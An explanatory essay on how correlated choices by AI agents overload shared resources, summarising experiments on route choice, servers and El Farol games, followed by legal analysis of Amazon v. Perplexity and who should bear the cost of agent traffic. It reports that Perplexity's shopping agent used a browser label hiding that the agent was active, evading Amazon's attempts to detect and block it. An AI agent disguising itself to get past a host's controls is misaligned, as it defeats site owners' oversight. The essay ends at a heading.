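Three identical people who cannot talk to each other have no way to settle who stays home. Staying home earns zero points, and going earns 1 point unless all three go, in which case each loses 1. If each goes with probability p, the other two both go with probability p², so going earns 1 − 2p² points on average. In equilibrium this must equal the zero points from staying home, so p is about 0.71 and the expected total is zero. If each went with a probability of about 0.41 instead, the expected total would be about 0.8. If they all reason alike and go, the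 total is −3.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a route-choice game in which drivers choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it. If four drivers split evenly, each trip takes 60 minutes. A driver who switched alone would take 80, so the even split is an equilibrium. The average trip takes 70 minutes if the drivers split three to one and 100 if they all take the same road.

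The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 1, because the even split is the only equilibrium and also the best outcome. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) reports the same for a similar network, but finds that uneven equilibria appear once at least half the drivers follow the crowd. Selfish choices matter more when the roads differ. If the second road always took 100 minutes, all four drivers could end up on the first at 100 minutes each, although sending two of them on the second road would cut the total from 400 minutes to 320. The price of anarchy would then be 1.25, because drivers ignore the delay they impose on others. With identical roads, any extra travel time comes from drivers failing to split evenly.

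### Independent and identical choices

Suppose 1,000 agents each send a job to one of two servers, and each server can accept 600. If every agent flips its own coin, each server receives 500 jobs on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A load above 600 is more than six standard deviations from the average, so it practically never happens. If all the agents follow the same coin flip, one server receives all 1,000 jobs and rejects 400, while the other sits idle. In both cases each agent picks each server half the time, so testing a single agent would not reveal the problem.

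The problem here is that the jobs are spread unevenly, since the servers have room for 1,200 in total and receive 1,000. High volume is a different problem, in which total demand exceeds total capacity. Spreading the jobs evenly would cost almost nothing, while buying more capacity would be wasteful because each server would need room for all 1,000.

Real agents usually fall between these extremes. If x is the share of drivers on one road, the average travel time is 60 + 160(x − ½)² minutes. Suppose each of N drivers is equally likely to take either road, and any two drivers' choices have correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The average of (x − ½)² is then ¼[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ], so the expected travel time is 60 + 40[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ] minutes.

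| Drivers | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.25 | Identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 min | 77.5 min | 100 min |
| 50 | 60.8 min | 70.6 min | 100 min |
| 1,000 | 60.04 min | 70.03 min | 100 min |

The variation from independent choices averages out in larger groups, but most of the harm from correlation remains however many drivers there are. The middle column is realistic for some models. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) measured correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that played a related game alongside a weaker model.

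### Why similar models choose alike

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. When told they would be rewarded for answering differently from a partner, two copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. The copies matched slightly more often than if they had each picked at random from the same four answers.

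The models seemed to understand the task. In their written reasoning, they mostly discussed finding an obscure answer, but copies of one model often found the same one. When neither matching nor differing was rewarded, copies agreed 58% of the time and people agreed 14% of the time, so the models had reduced their agreement from this baseline but not eliminated it.

Copies of a model do not always behave alike, however, because their behavior also depends on what they read. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a task in which four agents separately decided whether to participate, and the group did best when about a third of them did. Each prompt could include a long identifier made of random digits. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the identifier as a fraction between 0 and 1 and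 to participate if it was below one third.

This works well if every agent has its own identifier. When all four agents in a group shared one identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of the GPT groups and 88% of the Gemini groups, compared with about 20% for independent choices. Agents still participated about as often on average, but the groups' losses were more than three times as high as with independent choices. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous only 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance, so identical prompts alone do not explain the result.

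The shared identifier had made choices too similar within each group, but separate identifiers can fail too. Some common formats begin with the time of creation, so identifiers created together start with the same digits. In this experiment, those digits put every fraction far below one third, which led at least 93% of agents to participate.

### A warning that emptied a road

In their road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents built on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, for 60 simulated days. Each agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times from the last five days, and one of four daily reports. The researchers ran each version ten times.

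| Daily report | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 min | About two thirds changed roads each day |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 min | Stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The same, with a warning | 95 min | About 96% used the same road |

The warning was a single sentence predicting that many drivers would see the report and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Most agents stayed on their current road to avoid this, so the recommended road remained almost empty and the next day's report recommended it again. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. This was not an equilibrium, but none of the ten groups moved away from it, even when the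 researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

People did much better with the same warning. Journeys in twelve groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes both with and without the warning, about the same as if each person had chosen a road by coin flip. Some people usually took the less crowded road and others usually avoided it, and these habits roughly balanced. In groups of the same size, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road on fewer than one day in ten. The comparison is imperfect because the people earned a bonus for short journeys and the agents did not.

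In 24 further groups, people and agents shared the roads and all received the warning. With 5 agents among 20 drivers, both people and agents averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because most of the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. Even if all five people take that road, the 15 agents remain on the other one, where the journey takes 80 minutes. If the agents represented real commuters, those who delegated the choice would have longer journeys than those who chose for themselves.

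The large effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to travel times with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering, travel times under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents using GPT-6 Luna at its normal reasoning setting crowded one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. More reasoning can therefore produce a worse result if the agents all reach the same conclusion.

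### An idle server

Agents can also leave capacity unused when they have good reason to believe it is available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two simulated servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

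The agents first had trouble finding out that server A was working again. In a controlled version of the experiment, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions when the researchers hadn't explained that it might have recovered. With that explanation, 99% of the Haiku agents tried A if the report gave each server its own timestamps and labelled the figures as delayed, but only 1% did if a shorter report gave the same capacities.

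The researchers then showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. Nine jobs remained and there was one round left. A could complete six jobs and B two, so the group could finish eight:

| How the nine agents choose | Expected jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Someone assigns seven to A and two to B | 8 |
| Independently, each choosing A with the best probability (74%) | 7.40 |
| Independently, in equilibrium (81% choose A) | 7.29 |
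| All choose A | 6 |

GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. This result was also not an equilibrium, because an agent that joined eight others at A had a two-thirds chance of success, while B would certainly have accepted its job. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B and completed 4.88 jobs. Compared with the best assignment, selfish but independent agents would have lost about 0.7 of a job, while agents that made identical choices lost two.

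The record still helped some groups. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 2.12 jobs without it and 6.00 with it. Luna and Haiku gained almost nothing, because about half of their agents chose A even without the record, which already spread the jobs fairly well. When the researchers reduced A's capacity to three, the record lowered Luna's total from 4.71 to 3.75 because the agents, though all correctly informed, acted on the information together.

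Crowding caused no missed deadlines when only six jobs were left or when the agents had a second round to try again. The harm from crowding therefore depends on whether the server they all choose can finish their jobs in time.

### Overload at the bar

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran the El Farol game 43 times with three or four agents. With four agents and room for two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each flip a fair coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds, because three or more choose to use it in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes.

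The coin-flip baseline is a good target for safety, but selfish agents would not behave that way under these rules. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own points, and staying away while there was room was penalised as much as joining a crowd. In equilibrium, the chance that at most one of the other three goes equals the chance that all three go. This gives (1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³, so each agent goes with a probability of about 0.65, and together they overload the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than this and the larger models did worse, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

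Personality prompts strongly affected how often agents overloaded the resource. With three agents and capacity for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as a baseline whose average demand matched capacity, while optimistic agents did so in 89%. Requesting the resource too often is enough to explain the optimists' result without synchronisation, since three independent agents that each request it 80% of the time would overload it in about 90% of rounds.

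Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents by behaviour into three types, which they compare to the tribes in the novel *Lord of the Flies*. Nearly half the agents requested the resource in about 85% of rounds and rarely got it. A quarter held back so much that some never got it in 100 rounds. The rest asked at a more moderate rate and were much more successful. The agents could not communicate and did not know who the others were, so the tribes are statistical categories rather than groups that agreed to act together.

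Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents built on GPT-2 and other very small models. A separate program turned each model's prediction of demand into a probability of requesting the resource. In some versions, it also adjusted each agent's behaviour after wins and losses or sorted agents into tribes. Combining different models with learning caused more overload than simple independent choice when the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, and less when it had room for more.

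This result is partly arithmetic, because with tribes an average of three or four of the seven agents requested the resource even when more could use it. That is too many requests when there is room for two agents and too few when there is room for five. The simple agents also had an advantage, because the experiment set their probability of asking so that the average number of requests matched the capacity. Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two chargers, but this works only if the software knows how many cars and chargers there are.

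Johnson also reports that when the resource had room for only one agent, some agents won 84% of rounds while the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. An agent could win an overloaded round only by staying away, so most of these wins came from avoiding a crowded resource.

Chong and colleagues found a similar limit to individual success in a game where 11 agents tried to choose the less popular of two sides. One copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the ten copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it played against. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did clearly worse than the weaker agents. A simple model explains this pattern. The weaker agents choose one side 54% of the time, and the stronger ones choose the opposite side 74% of the time. These tendencies cancel when stronger agents make up about 14% of the group. Above that share, the side the stronger agents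 favour tends to be the more popular one. Each mix was run only one to three times, so this is weak evidence of where the advantage disappears.

### When information helps

Information about other agents seems to help in some experiments and harm in others. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, in an El Farol game with room for seven. Groups generally did worse when agents could see more of one another's past choices. But in the road experiment, reporting the previous day's travel times cut the average travel time from 96 minutes to 71.

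In the server experiment, showing agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round hurt in one situation and helped in another. When neither server had failed, seeing these counts made Luna agents move together. All 16 chose A, the ten that A refused all moved to B, and the remaining eight all returned to A. They finished sooner without the counts. During the recovery, agents could use the counts to tell that A was working again, and Haiku agents missed 20% of deadlines with them, compared with 74% without. Information is most useful when agents learn something new about the resource from it, but it is most likely to cause trouble when it gives them all the same reason to move.

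Even the format of the information agents read can change the result. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, 17 agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered together when they read a short numerical summary but not when they read a histogram. Claude agents did the opposite at the larger of two step sizes. The experiment did not involve limited capacity, but it gives good reason to doubt that a result found with one prompt will hold with another. The road experiment's prompts also told agents to think about how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged them to overthink the warning.

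Groups of 3 to 50 agents are far smaller than the number that might use a real service. Real agents would also have different instructions and arrive at different times, which should make them behave less alike. But they may read the same status page or search result, and the earlier calculation shows that adding agents does not remove the correlation between them.

### Remedies

Giving each agent a different random number is the most promising simple remedy, though it does not work for every model. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each prompt without explaining what to do with it:

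| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

The last two columns used the same set of numbers, and the agents chose A about equally often overall in both. The improvement came from giving different numbers to agents in the same group, much as randomised retry delays spread out requests. Haiku's choices did not depend on the numbers, and Luna improved only slightly. In the game that Chong and colleagues studied, private numbers made the stronger agents less alike in some groups but did not restore their advantage.

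Clear instructions can help models that do not use the numbers unless told to. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and all the others to use A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. A rule that still sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B but let the others choose helped Haiku and hurt Luna, whose other agents also sent many jobs to B. Telling Haiku agents how many others were competing made no difference.

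Asking agents to be random is less reliable. In the participation task, Ezaki and colleagues told agents to choose randomly and independently, but 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups with a shared identifier were unanimous, compared with 18% expected by chance. Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more variable, reduced matching answers in the naming experiment, but the models still matched more often than people did. Mori and Johnson found that having a program randomly reverse 15% of final decisions preserved more variation than changing the temperature.

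Using different models can also help. In the naming experiment, Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models matched 8% of the time when they were trying to differ, compared with 27% for pairs of the same model. But buying agents from several companies does not guarantee varied behaviour, because their models can follow the same rule. When GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models read the same identifiers in the participation task, they made the same choice more than 90% of the time.

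Another option is to give agents different information. In road groups of 20, the average travel time was 65 minutes when 5 agents received the warning and the others received yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. About 70% of agents with travel times chose the previously less crowded road, but only 4% of those with the warning did, so warning roughly 30% of agents should produce an even split. That split would be hard to maintain, because the right proportion to warn depends on how each model responds. It also requires withholding a warning from some users to improve the result for the group.

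A central scheduler could assign seven jobs to A and two to B and complete all eight, which independent random choices cannot do reliably. Ezaki and colleagues suggest using an AI as the coordinator but did not test one, and an ordinary program could coordinate the agents if it knew the capacities. Many hosts, including GitHub, already have load balancers that choose the server for each agent, but these cannot help when agents choose between campsites, sellers or times of day. An agent provider could easily give each of its agents a different random number for making such choices. It would have a commercial reason to do so, since its customers would lose time or miss bookings when its agents crowded together.

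## Amazon v. Perplexity: user, agent provider or host

An agent provider can spread out its agents' requests or send fewer of them, but it has less reason to do so if the law treats every request as the user's own. In August 2026, a US appeals court took that view of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon. Amazon complained about security, its customers' shopping experience and its right to refuse agents, not about server load. But the judges had to decide who acts when an agent requests a page, and their answer affects whether anyone is responsible for the combined load of a million agents.

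### What the CFAA requires

Congress enacted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to stop people from breaking into computers. At first it protected only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. Since 1996 it has covered any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which includes practically every web server. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026) lists what Amazon had to show:

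1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
5. One or more people suffered losses of at least $5,000 in total within a year.

The CFAA's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. Maxine Chesney, the trial judge, found that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, partly on the many hours its employees worked on tools to detect and block Comet. Under *Hamidi*, that spending would not count as damage in a trespass claim. A host with good filters and no slowdown might therefore have a claim under the CFAA but not for trespass. The appeals judges did not decide whether Amazon's costs counted. This is uncertain because the Supreme Court, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), described the losses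 in the statute as technological harms, such as corrupted files.

### How Comet shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. Its agent, the Assistant, is optional. When a user asks it to find a tent on Amazon, the work goes like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
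4. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

Only the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. PPC Land's *Why Amazon’s $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity sent no direct requests to Amazon.

Browsers usually identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active, so Amazon could not easily tell the agent from a customer. In a letter of 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the label after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

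### From the injunction to the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, and Judge Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company needed permission from both Facebook and its users once Facebook had told it to stay away. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

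At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia, a website for investors. But on 4 August, Tung and two other judges lifted the injunction on the ground that the user is the one who enters them.

Their opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, begins with the wording of the statute. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's servers, and held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not amount to entry. *Power Ventures* did not settle the question, because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

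The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping it. The judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an unusual browser. This is probably the best argument for the result, because a prosecutor could use whatever meaning of "access" a court adopted in Amazon's civil suit.

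The ruling was narrow. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also points out, the judges left several questions open:

- whether Perplexity had authorization
- whether Amazon's spending was a loss under the CFAA
- whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort
- whether a provider with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the host's computers

Meta's Muse could raise the last of these questions because its browser runs on Meta's own machines. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

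On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of the law against hacking. If Amazon proves the accusation, it might also reopen the question of access, because the appeals judges limited their ruling to the facts then before them.

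### One defendant or a million

Suppose a million people each use an agent to shop at an online store, and the store spends $1 million a year on detecting and limiting the agents. If each user counts as the one accessing the store, an equal share of the cost is $1 per user, far below the $5,000 threshold. If a single agent provider counts as accessing the store on behalf of them all, the store has one defendant and a loss 200 times the threshold.

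Amazon's reading of the CFAA would therefore have removed two obstacles that hosts face under trespass law. One company would have been responsible for the combined harm from its agents, and the cost of blocking them might have counted as a loss. The Ninth Circuit's reading divides responsibility under the statute among users, none of whom causes a measurable loss.

People already accept this for browsers, though it may look like a loophole. If a sale attracts so many Chrome users that a store's website fails, nobody expects Google to pay. Perplexity made a similar comparison with Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout.

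The comparison with a browser works less well for load. A person using a browser decides how many pages to open, while an agent's software makes many of those decisions itself. Suppose a person comparing tents would open 5 pages and the agent opens 100. A million such tasks produce 100 million requests, 95 million of which result from how the agent works. The users did not choose the extra requests and probably do not know about them. It would be reasonable to hold the provider responsible for those requests and to treat the other 5 million like ordinary browsing.

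The Ninth Circuit's test doesn't draw this distinction, because it depends on which computer contacts the host. The load on the store would be the same whether Comet opened 100 pages from the user's laptop or a cloud agent opened them from its provider's machines. A provider worried about the CFAA now has a reason to run its agents on users' computers. That would make cumulative load harder to manage, since a host can more easily recognise and limit traffic from a provider's machines than from a million homes.

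The provider might still be liable under other kinds of claim. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped them avoid blocks by passing their requests through many internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal grounds. Goldman suggests that courts may look closely at how much an agent provider does for its users, but warns that nobody knows how much help would make a provider liable, so the results could be inconsistent and expensive for defendants.

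### Amazon's right to refuse

Amazon asked Perplexity to identify its agent and respect the limits Amazon sets on agents in customers' private accounts, according to the complaint quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should work openly and leave restaurants free to decline. Asking agents to identify themselves is reasonable for any host that has to plan its capacity, because the host can't set a separate limit for agents that pass as people.

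Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor whose users see fewer ads. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and Perplexity told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. It may therefore have a commercial motive for excluding Perplexity's, but a host with such a motive can also have a real problem with agents.

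Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, explained that only the browser communicates with Amazon, and the judges adopted this description. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Their concern extends beyond shopping because a broad reading would let any website make a program's access a possible crime by objecting to it.

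### Wu's presumption

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees with the result but not with a test based on where the agent runs. Many agents are moving to their providers' servers, so the same task could be lawful on a laptop and a federal crime in the cloud. Wu would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. If it follows the user's directions, its provider would be presumed to have the user's permission to enter.

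The presumption would end if the provider used the visit for its own purposes. Someone who asks an agent to buy a tent accepts that the provider must process the page, but does not agree to let the provider use their account for other commercial projects. The host would have to show that a particular visit served such a project. This could be difficult because the host never sees the user's instruction, although Wu points out that it can examine the requests on its own servers and obtain the provider's records in a lawsuit.

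Wu would keep the presumption even though Perplexity disguised its agent. Wu argues that Amazon let the customer in and objected only to the customer's choice of software, which is a matter for Amazon's terms of service. Wu also notes that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites. If any host could create federal liability by objecting to an agent, Amazon would face the same risk as Perplexity.

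This is a better test of hacking than the location of a computer, but it would not address the load agents place on a website. A million agents can all follow their users' directions faithfully and still bring down a website. Wu leaves such harm to contract and tort, and would use the law of agency to divide responsibility according to whose errand the agent was running. If the errand is always the user's, responsibility is again split among a million users. A court would need to consider the number of requests separately from the purpose of the errand.

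### Delegation with limits

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, a July 2026 paper by Pattison, Lazar and colleagues, has more to offer a host with too much traffic. It proposes changing the law to reflect three principles:

- **Delegation.** People who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, within the limits that would apply to them in person.
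- **Transparency.** Agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorized them. Hosts should disclose which agents they block and why.
- **Proportional restriction.** A host may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction must suit its aim, no milder measure may achieve the same aim, and the costs must not outweigh the benefits.

Pattison and colleagues accept server load and infrastructure costs as legitimate reasons for restricting agents. Platforms told them that an agent answering one query may create 20 times as much traffic as a person, though this figure is anecdotal. They reject protection from competitors as a reason, and they doubt that lost advertising is one, because people may already use ad blockers. They would also let hosts ban crawlers that collect training data.

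On these principles, Perplexity should identify the Assistant, and Amazon should not exclude it merely to protect advertising or its own agents. Amazon could still restrict the Assistant for security reasons if it had good enough evidence. The appeals judges found this evidence limited. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

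A host could justify a limit with evidence about a class of agents, without proving that any single agent did damage. It could also act before a failure if testing showed a credible way for the harm to happen. This would help the booking site, but under the principle a host would also need better evidence than eBay had when it predicted that other companies would follow Bidder's Edge.

The requirement to use the mildest effective measure is harder to apply. If a one-second cache solved the problem, the booking site could not ban agents, but the requirement does not specify who would pay for the cache. Amazon could easily afford one, along with experts to defend its restrictions, while the Community Science Institute, which runs a small water-quality website, could afford neither. A fair version of the rule would let small hosts use simple limits without first proving that every alternative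 had failed.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of efforts to avoid them. When several parties could each have prevented a harm, the law can do this by placing the cost of the harm on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm, but not ones that cost more.

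The user, the agent provider, the host and the model developer are the main candidates for responsibility for load from agents. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model inside the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic are both developers and providers, but many providers build agents on another company's model.

| Party | Knows the total? | Can reduce it cheaply? | Benefits from the traffic? | Can pay? |
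|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows only the errand | Can stop or slow one agent | Saves time | Only small amounts |
| Agent provider | Can count its own agents' requests, but not its rivals' | Can change a default for all its agents | Earns fees or attracts customers | Usually, though some are small |
| Model developer | Sees calls to the model, but not always the requests to websites | Can train a model to wait or stop, but cannot control every product that uses it | Earns fees for use of the model | Usually |
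| Host | Sees the whole load, but often not who sent it | Can cache, block or add capacity | Gains sales on some sites and nothing on others | Varies from Amazon to volunteers |

Perplexity receives a screenshot for each step its agents take on Amazon, so it could count those steps even though its own machines never contact the store. It could also tell the Assistant to take fewer steps. Its place in this table therefore does not depend on who "accesses" Amazon.

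The booking site is an example of how the costs may compare. Suppose one provider runs 40,000 of the 59,400 agents that bring the site's mean response time to 100 milliseconds.

If every user spent five minutes finding and changing a setting, they would spend 4,950 hours in total. If the provider changed its default from one check a minute to one every five minutes, the load would fall from 990 to about 457 requests a second and the mean time to less than 2 milliseconds. This would take an engineer perhaps a day, but customers would learn of a cancellation after two and a half minutes on average instead of 30 seconds.

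If the page is the same for everyone, the host's one-second cache works even better, and customers would hardly notice the delay. The host is then the cheapest cost avoider. But if the page shows each member's own discounts and saved bookings, one stored copy cannot serve everyone, and changing the provider's default is probably cheapest. Much of what an agent does in a customer's Amazon account involves personalized pages like this.

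The provider may not make the change voluntarily, even if it is the cheapest solution. Its customers want to be first to book an available campsite, and they would lose places to the other 19,400 agents, which would still check every minute. A rule that applied to all providers would remove this disadvantage.

In asking for a new hearing, Amazon also argued that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against harmful agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon meant that the law should support its decisions to exclude them. On Calabresi's reasoning, however, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should also bear its cost. The argument therefore helps Amazon only if it needs the provider's cooperation to prevent the harm, for example because it cannot recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself.

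Profit and wealth are weaker grounds for choosing who pays. It seems fair that a company earning money from traffic should pay some of the cost of that traffic, but the user and sometimes the host also benefit. Charging whoever is richest would make Amazon pay when it is the host and OpenAI pay when it is the provider, even if a small company on the other side could have prevented the problem in an afternoon. Ability to pay matters more as a practical limit, because a $1 million bill gives a start-up with $100,000 little more incentive to prevent harm than a $100,000 bill does.

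Some agents have no provider in the usual sense. People can run OpenClaw, for example, on their own machines, so there may be no company with a record of all its requests. The maintainers of such software can still set sensible defaults, as in the change to setup-uv for downloads from PyPI, but they may be volunteers with no money to pay damages.

For uncertain cases, Calabresi suggested placing the cost on the party that could most easily pay someone else to prevent the harm. This is another reason to place it on providers rather than users, because a provider can negotiate one agreement with a host to cover a million agents, whereas each user would need a separate one. The model developer is usually a poor first choice because it may not know which websites an agent visits. A provider that pays for the harm can still demand better-behaved models from the developer.

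### Strict liability and contract

Strict liability would make a provider pay for the harm its agents cause even if it had taken reasonable care. The provider, rather than a court, would decide how often an agent should check for a campsite, knowing that it would pay for any resulting delay or extra servers. Unlike a rule that only requires care, strict liability would also give the provider a reason to consider whether some errands are worth running at all.

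A serious objection to making providers compensate the host in full is that the host could become careless. Suppose the booking site could prevent $20,000 of harm by spending $1,000 on a cache. If providers had to cover all the harm, the site would have no financial reason to buy the cache. The providers of coding agents might have to pay for GitHub's outage of 17 August, even though a badly configured scaling rule turned heavy traffic into a failure. Courts could reduce the award when the host was at fault, but they would have to judge what a careful host does. They would still have to divide the harm among providers when several contributed.

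Contract terms let a host set rules in advance. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service, and Amazon's customers have agreed to those terms. Amazon can close the accounts of people who break them. But Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any accounts over the Assistant, perhaps because it does not want to lose customers. Suing customers for damages would be pointless, since each one's share of any loss is tiny.

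The provider may not have agreed to the host's terms, but a host could still try the claim that survived in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, that a company induced its customers to break their contracts. The host could then sue a single defendant, and the court would not have to decide who accesses a computer.

The main danger of relying on terms of service, as Goldman describes it, is that people doing ordinary things online could unknowingly become liable if websites use their terms more aggressively to keep people out. To avoid this, they would have to check the terms of every site they visited. A large platform could write terms that exclude a rival's agents while permitting its own. A small site could write the same terms, but an agent provider with millions of customers would have little reason to read them.

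Direct agreements between hosts and providers avoid some of these problems. Wu points to Shopify, whose system lets agents find products and pay for them, and to a shared standard from OpenAI and Stripe for purchases through agents. In both cases the host makes a sale, so it has a reason to admit the agent and can recover the cost of serving it. A site that publishes free information makes no sale and would need another way to recover that cost.

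## Charging for automated traffic on stock exchanges and the web

A site that sells nothing could recover the cost of serving agents by charging for each request. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem long before AI agents, because trading programs send huge numbers of orders and complete few trades. Canada and Italy began to charge for this traffic in 2012. Messages fell sharply in both countries, but there is good evidence that some other traders ended up paying more. Charging is still rare on the web. When popular sites turned away programs with AI companies' names in October 2026, they asked for payment in 3.9% of cases.

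### Orders that never become trades

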